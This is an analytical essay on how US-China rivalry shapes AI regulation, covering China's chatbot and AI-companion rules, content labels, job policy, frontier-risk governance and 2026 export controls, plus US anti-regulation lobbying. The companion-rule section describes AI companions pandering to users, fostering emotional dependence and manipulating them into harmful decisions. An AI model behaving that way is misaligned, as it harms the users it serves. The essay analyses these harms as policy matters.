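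Other differences could have produced the same pattern. SAMR acted against Trip.com after repeated complaints from hotels, and AI developers have no comparable group of small businesses that depend on them. The Anti-Monopoly Law's rules on abuse apply to dominant companies, and Trip.com had more than half of its market. No Chinese chatbot company was obviously that dominant in a market with over a thousand approved services. The platforms are also much older, which would put the two industries in different phases of Zhang's cycle.

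SAMR did act against a platform's use of AI. Trip.com used what it called an "AI business assistant" to detect hotels that charged less elsewhere and prompt them to change their prices. SAMR examined the code of such tools and treated them as part of the offence. The lenient treatment therefore applies to companies that develop AI models, not to platforms that use AI to control their merchants.

### What officials have said

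Chinese leaders often name competition as a reason to develop AI, but much more rarely as a reason to regulate it less. In late April 2023, between the strict draft and the softer final text, the Politburo called for the development of general AI. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* says this was the first time a Politburo summary had done so, and that earlier plans rarely mentioned general systems. Jiang and Feng, in the South China Morning Post, linked the statement to ChatGPT's popularity.

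This statement is the best official evidence for the race explanation because it came while ministries were negotiating the final text, and all of them would have read it. But it came from the Politburo's regular quarterly meeting on the economy. In the same sentence, the Politburo told officials to take account of risks, and it mentioned no other country. A ministry could have read the sentence as an order to catch up with OpenAI or to find new sources of growth.

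Later statements mix the two aims in the same way. CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* concludes from remarks by Wu Zhaohui, a deputy science minister, and a summary of a State Council meeting that the government saw AI as a way to transform the economy, especially manufacturing, and to make China more competitive internationally. In the April 2025 speech translated by CSET, Xi asked for self-reliance in AI and for faster work on AI laws. If he thought regulation would make China lose the race, he would have had reason to say so in that speech.

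Sheehan gives the clearest statement that competition led to milder policy. In the podcast, Sheehan says that the top leadership decided AI policy needed more balance after three years under the CAC. According to Sheehan, the leadership had realised that the economy was doing badly and that ChatGPT had left China behind, so it put the NDRC in charge of coordinating the ministries. Sheehan had heard this from others and was fairly confident of it, but does not say which of the two reasons mattered more. Sheehan also dates the decision to mid-to-late 2023 and into 2024, so it may have come too late to influence the Interim Measures, though the NDRC was already their second signatory.

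The NDRC's use of its new role suggests a concern with the economy. According to Singer and Sheehan, it promoted reviews that require agencies to consider how a new regulation would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. A government that had just frightened investors with the platform crackdown would want such reviews even if it had no rival. The reviews also apply to policy in general, not just to AI.

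Some Chinese experts leave the race out entirely. Zhang Linghan's China Daily commentary *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) describes Chinese AI policy as a series of quick responses to concrete problems, in which regulators step in when a technology starts to cause visible social harm. This plausibly explains the rules on delivery algorithms and deepfakes. It doesn't explain why the CAC proposed strict rules for chatbots in April 2023 and dropped many of them by July, although the harms had not changed.

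None of these sources is a drafter explaining why a particular clause disappeared. Angela Zhang links the softer text to the rivalry, as do Singer and Sheehan, but all three are outside observers. Zhang told The Wire China that regulators finished the rules in three months to assure investors that they meant to help the industry, a motive that concerns confidence at home.

### What two episodes can establish

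The platform crackdown and the treatment of AI developers differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. The products, the state of the economy, the agencies in charge and the age of the industry all changed along with the perceived gap with the United States. The state's interests changed too. Zhang points out that the government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which makes it reluctant to regulate them strictly. Any of these differences could account for some of the leniency, but two cases are too few to tell how much.

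These cases can rule out simple claims, since one counterexample is enough. The government can ease off without a race, as it did with platforms in spring 2022. Rivalry with the United States is not enough to protect a company, because the trade war and the chip blacklists were already under way when regulators turned on Ant and Alibaba. A weak economy does not guarantee protection either, since it did not protect Trip.com.

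More likely, the slump and the memory of the crackdown led to a general easing from 2022, and the race gave AI developers an additional argument for relief. That argument probably made little difference in 2023, when nearly every large technology company was getting relief. It seems to have mattered more by 2026, when platforms had lost their protection and AI developers had mostly kept theirs. The judgement about 2023 could easily be wrong. The comments that the NDRC and the other ministries made on the April draft would settle the matter, but they are not public.

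## What does China still restrict in AI at home?

China's firmest domestic limits on AI concern what a system may say to the public. The bans on political content have not shrunk since 2023. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, and by mid-July three of the biggest chatbot apps had withdrawn the characters their users had built. Developers have far fewer binding duties concerning dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

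### Political content

Before release, a developer must show that its chatbot meets TC260's pass marks on forbidden topics, and CAC teams test the model with their own questions. Companies used to see the CAC as the "bad cop" of technology policy, but Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that it has reportedly become far more accommodating since ChatGPT and now offers to help them comply.

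The list of forbidden content hasn't become milder, though. The drafters of the companion rules cut several other duties between the two versions, but evidently felt no pressure to trim the content bans. The CAC's draft of December 2025 banned content that endangers national security, harms the nation's honour or undermines ethnic unity, among other things. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa published in a Japanese translation (2026), adds incitement to subversion or separatism, violations of socialist core values, and "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that contradict its own. Most of these bans already existed elsewhere, so the additions changed little in practice.

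Content control became the top priority of AI policy during the crackdown years, according to Singer and Sheehan. It probably hurts developers' ability to compete less than one might expect, because regulators keep most foreign chatbots out, so nearly all of a developer's rivals for Chinese users face the same tests.

Developers would also find it hard to argue that political rules will make China lose to the United States, because they caught up while obeying those rules. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, say that Chinese AI companies still face perhaps the highest compliance burden in the world, and that their rapid progress has probably made regulators somewhat bolder. The rules may still have slowed that progress, since nobody knows how good the models would have been without them.

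### Labels on AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry two kinds of label. One is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken statement in a recording. The other is in the file's metadata and records that AI produced the content and which provider's service it came from. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and warn viewers when it shows that AI made the content.

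This requirement grew stricter while the CAC relaxed its chatbot rules. Sheehan traces it from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, when officials hardly enforced it, through later regulations and standards. Unlike the standard for chatbot tests, the labeling standard was ready when its regulation came out, and the standard and regulation took effect on the same day. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy experts called this a "pioneering breakthrough" because it made the regulation easier to follow and enforce.

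Labels place little burden on developers. They don't restrict how a developer trains a model or what the model can do, and they help the authorities trace fabricated news to a provider. However, a screenshot of a picture doesn't keep the metadata, so the system works better against careless users than against determined ones.

### What the companion rules require

The CAC issued the companion rules on 10 April 2026 with the NDRC, SAMR, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. They cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research are exempt as long as they don't involve such interaction.

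The boundary is hard to draw because a writing assistant can turn into a confidant, as Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out. The rules leave much of that judgement to the companies. Singer and Sheehan describe a technical test that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed while the rules were still a draft. A conversation would count as emotional if it met two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, what it recognises affects its answers, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". Under such a test, a chatbot could move in and out of the regulation's scope during a single conversation.

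The central duty concerns emotional dependence. A provider may not pander to users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer. It also may not manipulate them emotionally into decisions against their own interests or design a service to replace social contact. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, notes that the ban on pandering applies to a pattern of behaviour rather than to particular harmful content. A companion that never says anything objectionable could still break the ban by agreeing with everything.

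The provider must also remind users every two hours to watch their time, warn those who show signs of dependence that they are talking to AI, and let users leave as soon as they ask. If a user seems extremely distressed, the system must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If a user shows clear signs of planning suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

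The strictest provisions protect minors. Providers may not offer them a virtual partner, relative or other close relationship, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Providers must also build a mode for minors that limits how long they use the service and lets guardians block characters and restrict spending.

A provider must complete a safety assessment before launch, after major technical changes, and once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The CAC's provincial offices review the reports every year and can inspect the company, and app stores must check that an app's paperwork is complete. Just Security found that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, the harm the rules are meant to prevent.

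### How the draft changed

The CAC published the draft alone on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. The table compares the main changes.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services with emotional interaction | Services with sustained emotional interaction; exemptions for work, education and similar tools |
| Training models on users' conversations | Only with each user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
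| User about to attempt suicide | A person takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companions allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned; consent needed for other services under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

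The clause on training data would have hurt companies most. Existing standards let developers collect users' conversations unless the user objects, and almost all Chinese developers train their models on these conversations. In February 2026, before the final text appeared, Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would soften or drop the clause because it would badly damage China's competitiveness in AI. Their prediction was correct, which makes it better evidence than an explanation offered afterwards, but it doesn't show whether officials were thinking of American rivals or of Chinese companies' business at home.

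The CAC may have dropped the human takeover because of problems with the measure itself. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Human takeovers would also have been very hard to staff.

The final text is stricter than the draft on minors and fines. In 2023, by contrast, the CAC's final rules were more lenient on fines than its draft. The new maximum fine is only about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), but regulators can also order a company to stop the service. The NDRC is again listed second among the issuing agencies. Outsiders took its signature in 2023 as a sign of leniency, but this time it signed a text that was tougher on children's products than the CAC's draft.

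### The withdrawals of July 2026

Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its custom characters on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance's Doubao told users that its custom characters would go offline on 15 July, the day the rules took effect, and Alibaba's Qwen sent a similar notice the next morning, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). Doubao and Qwen had the most monthly active users of any consumer AI apps in China in March, with about 345 million and 166 million respectively.

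Users lost characters they had built for language practice, role-play and writing as well as romance, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Agents that shop or book things for people were unaffected. Some parents were relieved, but some people lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. One woman, Li Linlin, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

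The companies withdrew the features before any regulator had penalised them, and the rules don't forbid adults to have AI partners. The shutdowns are therefore better evidence of how companies react to an unclear rule than of enforcement, though Roeingh treats them as proof that China enforced the rules. The regulation was almost certainly the main cause, since all three companies acted within about two weeks of the deadline. An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on products with poor commercial prospects. Doubao mentioned only "product function adjustments". For a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, custom characters were probably not worth the risk of an order to suspend the service.

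Smaller companion apps kept running, and Doubao sent its users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app built around such characters. Just Security reports that Maoxiang's minor mode offers only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. But the app's privacy policy says only that it "may" verify a user's age, and children can register with an adult's identity number. So the rules may have moved many users' attachments to other apps without ending them.

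### Industry's objection and the regulators' reasons

*ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that some companies, which it doesn't name, warned that rigid rules would impede innovation. The government had some reason to listen. Dong and Wang's *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026) notes that the government's 2017 AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that the State Council's AI+ document asked in 2025 for faster development of companion apps. Industry estimates put the companion market at 50 billion yuan in 2025, rising to more than 120 billion by 2027.

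The final text is meant to preserve part of that market. It encourages companions for elderly people and services for children, supports Chinese work on algorithms and chips, and promises tolerant supervision. A CAC official described its purpose as the sound development and regulated use of these services, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

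The official reasons for the rules were dependence, harm to mental and physical health, leaks of private information and extremist ideas. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20 percent tended to depend on AI, and about as many preferred chatting with AI to talking with people. Chinese policy experts often cited the American lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida teenager who had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a companion app. Roeingh adds that observers have linked the rules to China's falling birth rate, but this motive remains speculative.

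Beijing limited children's gaming in 2021 for similar reasons, and the companion rules apply the same approach to AI. AI companions bring in money and users' conversations, but China doesn't need them to keep up with OpenAI. So officials could regulate them strictly as long as they protected the supply of training data.

### Jobs

China's policy on AI and employment is newer and much softer. In early 2024 Sheehan asked about a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks, and they put job losses sixth. In a similar exercise two years later, job losses came second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan stresses that the samples are tiny, but official documents have also given more weight to job losses.

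Several of Sheehan's contacts separately named the same turning point. In 2024, as Baidu was expanding its driverless taxis in Wuhan, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The phrase spread widely online after a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian. People were already worried about work because wages and hiring had never properly recovered from the pandemic.

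The AI+ document of 2025 called for assessments of how AI applications would affect employment. A national standard then gave general guidance on conducting them but did not make them mandatory. In January 2026 the human resources ministry promised policy documents on the subject, but nothing concrete had followed two months later. The Five-Year Plan in March also included a commitment to address the effects of AI on employment.

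The firmest step came from a labour arbitrator in a case that Beijing's human resources bureau publicised. An employer had dismissed someone because AI could now do the job. Chinese law allows dismissal after a material change in circumstances that is unforeseeable and outside the employer's control. Adopting AI is the employer's own decision, so the arbitrator found the dismissal unlawful. Sheehan thinks the authorities want to slow layoffs and buy time. If other employers have to follow this reasoning, it will burden companies that use AI without limiting what developers can automate.

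### Frontier risks

Xi warned of unprecedented risks from AI in April 2025. He raised AI safety again in July 2026, in his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he spoke of dangers internal and external to AI systems. Kristy Loke, writing in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), sees an overlap with the Western distinction between AI that escapes human control and people who misuse it.

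The contributors disagree about how much the speech reflects actual practice. Triolo calls it groundbreaking and describes a safety community that has matured greatly within a year. Graylin reports that regulators still understand "safety" mainly as security and control of information, and that the leading developers treat it as a compliance issue. They give little attention to misuse for chemical or biological weapons and hardly any to loss of control over AI.

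Both accounts could be accurate, since Triolo mostly describes research institutes and Graylin mostly describes regulators and companies. Graylin's account is more informative about what developers have to do, though it depends on private conversations. Some developers also told Graylin that American chip restrictions make them less safe because they have less computing power for tests. That may be true, but companies that want more chips would have a reason to say so either way.

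Leading Chinese scientists are aware of the danger. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes speeches they gave in Chinese to domestic audiences, so they were probably not just trying to impress foreigners. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that developers should build stronger defences instead of slowing down, but the academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, and the laboratory does some of the country's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

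The institutions that could act on these concerns have little formal power. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing organisations. The Shanghai laboratory may have the strongest testing skills, but it also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them.

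Companies' promises are voluntary too. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising to test their models for dangers. No regulator penalises companies that break these commitments. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, is also guidance, although it discusses loss of human control.

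Such guidance can quickly lead to rules, however. The 2025 framework listed dependence on humanlike AI among its risks, and the CAC published its draft rules on AI companions three months later. In spring 2026, ten government departments issued measures on ethics review, the closest China has come to a binding rule on research. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and certain projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health need an outside expert review. The measures require organisations to follow a procedure but do not limit how capable a model may become.

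### Competitive cost or political sensitivity?

If China decided which harms to regulate based on competitiveness, its rules would be strict where they hold developers back little. If it decided based on political sensitivity, they would be strict wherever the party feels threatened, however much they hold developers back. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Harm | Binding duty on developers | Political sensitivity | Competitive cost of strict rules |
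|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | Strict, with tests before release | High | Moderate |
| Unlabelled AI content | Strict | Fairly high | Low |
| Children's attachment to AI companions | Strict, including a ban | Moderate | Low |
| Use of private conversations for training | Partial | Low | High |
| Job losses | None specific | High | High |
| Help with weapons, loss of control | Few | Low so far | Uncertain |

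China's demands on political content are evidence against explaining its AI restrictions by cost alone, because they burden developers heavily and bring them no commercial benefit. Political sensitivity doesn't fully explain the restrictions either. Few things worry the party more than angry workers, yet it has placed no binding limit on automation, which it also wants for growth. Both considerations appear in the companion rules, whose drafters strengthened the protection of children but relaxed the clause on training data.

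China's approach to frontier risks is the hardest to interpret. It has no strict limits on capability, which may be because they would set China back in a race. But developers already have to test their chatbots before release, and adding a basic set of questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons would take fairly little extra work, so competition does not explain well why such tests remain voluntary. A likelier reason is that Chinese regulators tend to wait for visible harm, and no AI disaster of this kind has yet happened in China.

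## Which new controls on AI has the rivalry created?

Since early 2025 China has increasingly limited the transfer of AI technology, staff and company ownership abroad, as well as foreign access to its models. Within two years the controls grew from unpublished instructions to researchers into a draft list of 23 technologies. They show that treating AI as a race can add rules as well as remove them. An official who judges every rule by whether it weakens China's position would see a test that delays a chatbot as a burden, but not a ban on selling the chatbot's developer to an American company.

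### Travel and recruitment

The first controls applied to people. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the press reported limits on foreign travel by some of its staff and on recruiters who wanted to hire them. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal what they knew. Only press reports describe these limits, so outsiders don't know how many people they covered or what happened to anyone who refused.

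By July 2026 China had extended its travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also reported that the government was considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The travel curbs partly fit Singer and Sheehan's link between technological confidence and control, since DeepSeek's R1 had given China technology worth guarding. But the travel curbs did not affect what DeepSeek could build or release at home.

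### Meta and Manus

Manus, a start-up founded in China, became famous in spring 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products. Less than two weeks later, several Chinese ministries opened an investigation.

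In April 2026 the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment banned Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that its arrangement with Meta had ended and that it was independent again. The ban worked even though Manus had already left China. A Fudan University institute had criticised such moves as "bathing-style" expansion abroad, apparently meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origin before a sale.

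The NDRC, the ministry associated with the softer chatbot rules of 2023, also stopped the sale. These two positions are consistent if it wanted a strong AI industry that stays Chinese. The case cannot show how much the buyer's nationality mattered, because there was no similar bid from a company elsewhere, such as in Europe, to compare it with.

The Straits Times reports that, besides Manus, the authorities investigated whether other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. In early June they issued broad rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

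### The talks on overseas access

Three unnamed people told Reuters that the commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies in June and early July 2026 about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. They said NDRC officials also attended. The Straits Times carried the Reuters report, and neither the ministry nor the NDRC commented.

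According to one or more of these people, officials discussed limits on both closed models and open ones, which users can download and run themselves. They also considered treating any leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The limits might have applied only to future models.

The officials clearly had American policy in mind. In June the United States had barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. One of them, Mythos, is built for cybersecurity work. Two of the sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in software and that the United States might use it against China. This is some of the most direct evidence that the rivalry produced a proposal for new controls. But keeping Chinese models at home would not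 protect Chinese software from Mythos. The proposal would make more sense as a way to deny the United States a similar tool, or as a response in kind to the American ban.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The draft would add 40 items, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine (商务部, 2026). The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The table shows how the draft would treat them.

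| Treatment | Main AI items |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Models trained on "core" national data; high-performance agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or central functions of government; technology with which AI generates and mutates malicious code |
| Licence required | Models trained on "important" national data; the largest or most capable models; agents above set performance levels; AI-assisted searches for software flaws; some designs for AI chips and fast links between them |
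| Automatic licence available | Open-source releases; data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; chip production abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
| No control | Access through programming interfaces, apps, websites or online software; small versions that run on a user's device; technology already published as open source or in papers |

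A large model needs a licence if it uses at least 10²⁶ computing operations (presumably counted over its training), has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. Rong Zhihui reports that one threshold for agents covers those that can split a task into a chain of 20 or more steps and complete at least 90 percent of them. Another covers systems in which 60 or more agents work together.

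玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a state-media commentary account, argues in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that such figures spare companies from guessing what regulators want. Developers can count parameters, but the top-ten condition leaves more guesswork because rankings differ between benchmarks and a new release can change them within days.

Under the draft's broad definition, a company exports a technology if it sells ownership of it abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The third condition would cover another case like Manus. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), said the registration duty therefore applies to investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers.

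Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers would also count as an export. A Chinese developer that put the same model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence, which the commerce ministry says it will grant almost as soon as the developer reports the export. For other restricted exports, the developer would have to apply and wait for a decision.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, according to Rong Zhihui. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the world's top ten. The draft would hardly affect the published versions of the Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models, because they are already in the public domain. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to hand the model itself to a foreign company, though it could still sell access over the internet. 财新网 (Caixin) reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*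 (2026) that future open releases would qualify for automatic licences.

The October draft is milder than the ideas officials reportedly raised in the summer, because it does not restrict most foreign users' access and makes open releases easy. Two lawyers involved in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, that officials kept adjusting some of the AI items to match developments in the industry, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. This resembles the softening of the chatbot rules in 2023. However, the earlier drafts are not public, and state media has a reason to stress how well the ministries listened.

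Public consultation closed on 15 November, and by early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final version. One part has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before they export any listed technology, including for exports that were already under way on that date. They must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, then tell the ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, registered within a week and went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licences.

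### What the ministries gave as reasons

The commerce ministry's spokesperson justified the controls mainly on safety grounds, saying they were meant to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson warned that AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself could attack power grids, military systems or government networks, and would endanger everyone if criminals or other non-state groups obtained it. Xinhua also reported the ministry's assurance that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country. The ministries have indeed revised the catalogue several times since 2001.

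Other accounts put more weight on competition. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as an attempt to keep tools that Beijing considers vital in its contest with Washington. The trade specialist Wendy Cutler told China Money Network that the draft showed how fragile the two countries' trade truce was, and that the United States might respond with its own restrictions. Chinese commentators close to the official line were fairly open about this motive. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan said that updating the catalogue would stop other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology while they restrict China's own research.

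The AI race alone does not easily explain the solar items. The draft would ban exports of production technology for perovskite solar modules, a newer and potentially more efficient type in which Chinese companies lead. The ministry cites military and space uses, but solar panels are unlikely to decide who builds the best AI. China seems to be guarding its technological leads in general. Rivalry with the United States makes that more urgent for AI but is not the only reason for it.

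### Why AI companies fared better than Didi

Beijing may have similarly worried that Didi's data would reach American authorities, but the outward controls have hurt AI companies far less than the app-store ban and record fine hurt Didi. Manus lost a buyer but kept its business, and DeepSeek and MiniMax only filled in a form.

Timing explains part of the difference. The CAC acted only after Didi had listed, whereas the October draft specifies in advance what companies may not sell, so they can comply. The Manus ban, like the Didi review, came after the deal was public, but the government undid the transaction without shutting down the product. Officials may have learned to use narrower tools. They probably also did not want to damage companies whose success they were trying to keep in China.

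The judgement of "far less damage" applies to the companies, not to everyone connected with them. Manus's shareholders lost a sale worth at least $2 billion, and founders of other start-ups now have fewer ways to sell. Engineers who cannot travel are also harmed personally, in a way that does not appear in any company's accounts.

### Less danger, or only a protected lead?

The proposed ban on exporting self-modifying malicious software seems most likely to reduce danger. If it kept such technology from criminals abroad, people in every country would be safer, but it would not stop a Chinese company from developing the technology or the Chinese state from using it. The licence requirement for AI that finds software flaws has a less clear effect on safety. Attackers use such tools to break into systems, but defenders use them to fix flaws first, so refusing a licence could leave foreign software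 more exposed while China kept the tool.

Better security against theft could also help, since anyone who stole a powerful model could run it without the developer's safeguards. This was one of the ideas raised in the summer talks, and it would also protect China's lead.

Most of the list looks designed more to protect a technological lead than to prevent harm. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for preserving an advantage, but a technology does not become harmless when a better one appears. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), the lawyer Ren Qing describes the additions as core, foundational and advanced technologies, terms that describe their value rather than their risks. The main details companies must register are the buyer, destination, use and price, not whether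 the model would help someone build a weapon.

The draft's treatment of open models supports the same conclusion. It gives them automatic licences, even though a developer can't recall a model's parameters after publishing them and users can strip out the safeguards. A government mainly worried about misuse would scrutinise these releases most closely. Yuyuan Tantian reasonably replies that open models let researchers around the world test for dangers and build cheap safety tools, and that testing a model costs far less than training one. But the draft's rules on open release don't require anyone to have done such tests.

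None of these controls limits how capable a model may become inside China. Legal experts proposed stricter rules at a roundtable in May 2026, a summary of which appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would have required a simple filing, and more advanced ones a security review. Developers would have had to keep the most sensitive frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, within China or withhold them from the public, according to The Straits Times. Withholding them would have restricted Chinese users as well as foreign ones, and the October draft does not include this measure.

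## Does the race argument loosen rules in the United States in the same way?

The race argument works against regulation in both countries, but at different stages. American companies and officials use it mainly to prevent binding rules, while Chinese agencies write rules first and relax some of them afterwards. Its use is easier to document in Washington, where people openly cite China as their reason, but there is much less proof that it changed a decision.

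### How the argument reached Washington

China's 2017 AI plan quickly alarmed people in American defence and technology. Transformer reports that, in a sponsored magazine article, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the AI contest with China at least as consequential as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

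In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, told senators that restricting work on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The senators were questioning him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. A news photographer also captured his notes, which included a reply in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". *US-China AI Race* (2023) quotes the notes. It is a critical history of the race argument by the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter regulation of large technology companies.

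The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the rivalry official standing in 2021. It mostly recommended a larger role for government, including more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Much of this happened. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted chip exports. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind those restrictions, had worked at the commission. The race argument's first big successes in Washington were therefore new spending and new controls on China, neither of which required relaxing rules at home.

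### The antitrust bills of 2021 and 2022

Lobbyists used the same argument to protect large platforms that had little to do with AI. In 2021 members of the House of Representatives introduced several bills to limit the power of companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group to which all four belonged, published a paper claiming that the bills would endanger national security.

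The ACCESS Act would have made platforms share data and work with other companies' services, and the lobbyists warned that foreign organisations could benefit. Two other bills would have restricted acquisitions by large American platforms, and the lobbyists objected that foreign rivals could still buy any company they liked. They expected the bills together to undermine American leadership in technology.

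Five months earlier, SAMR had ordered Alibaba to make its services work with those of other platforms, much as the ACCESS Act would have required of American companies. Chinese platforms therefore already faced restrictions while Congress was debating whether to impose them on American companies.

Twelve former security officials then made the lobbyists' case in a public letter. According to the AI Now Institute, a Politico investigation found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Those ties make the letter weak evidence of what disinterested security experts thought, though they don't refute its arguments.

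None of the bills became law. That doesn't prove that the China argument stopped them, because the companies also lobbied on domestic grounds, such as the inconvenience to people who liked their products. President Biden had rejected the China argument in an executive order of July 2021, which said that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition and not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Schmidt's commission had itself described the concentration of the AI industry as a threat to American competitiveness, so someone who took the race seriously could have supported the antitrust bills for that reason.

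The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, brought up the race again in 2022 against a federal privacy bill, which also failed. By then, months before the release of ChatGPT, opponents of regulation had used the argument against rules on facial recognition, antitrust and privacy.

### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, ending its requirement to report safety tests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, said the success of DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump had been right, since the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, so its success can't have prompted the decision. China had also already gone further than Biden's order,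 since its Interim Measures, which included tests before release, came into force two months before he signed it.

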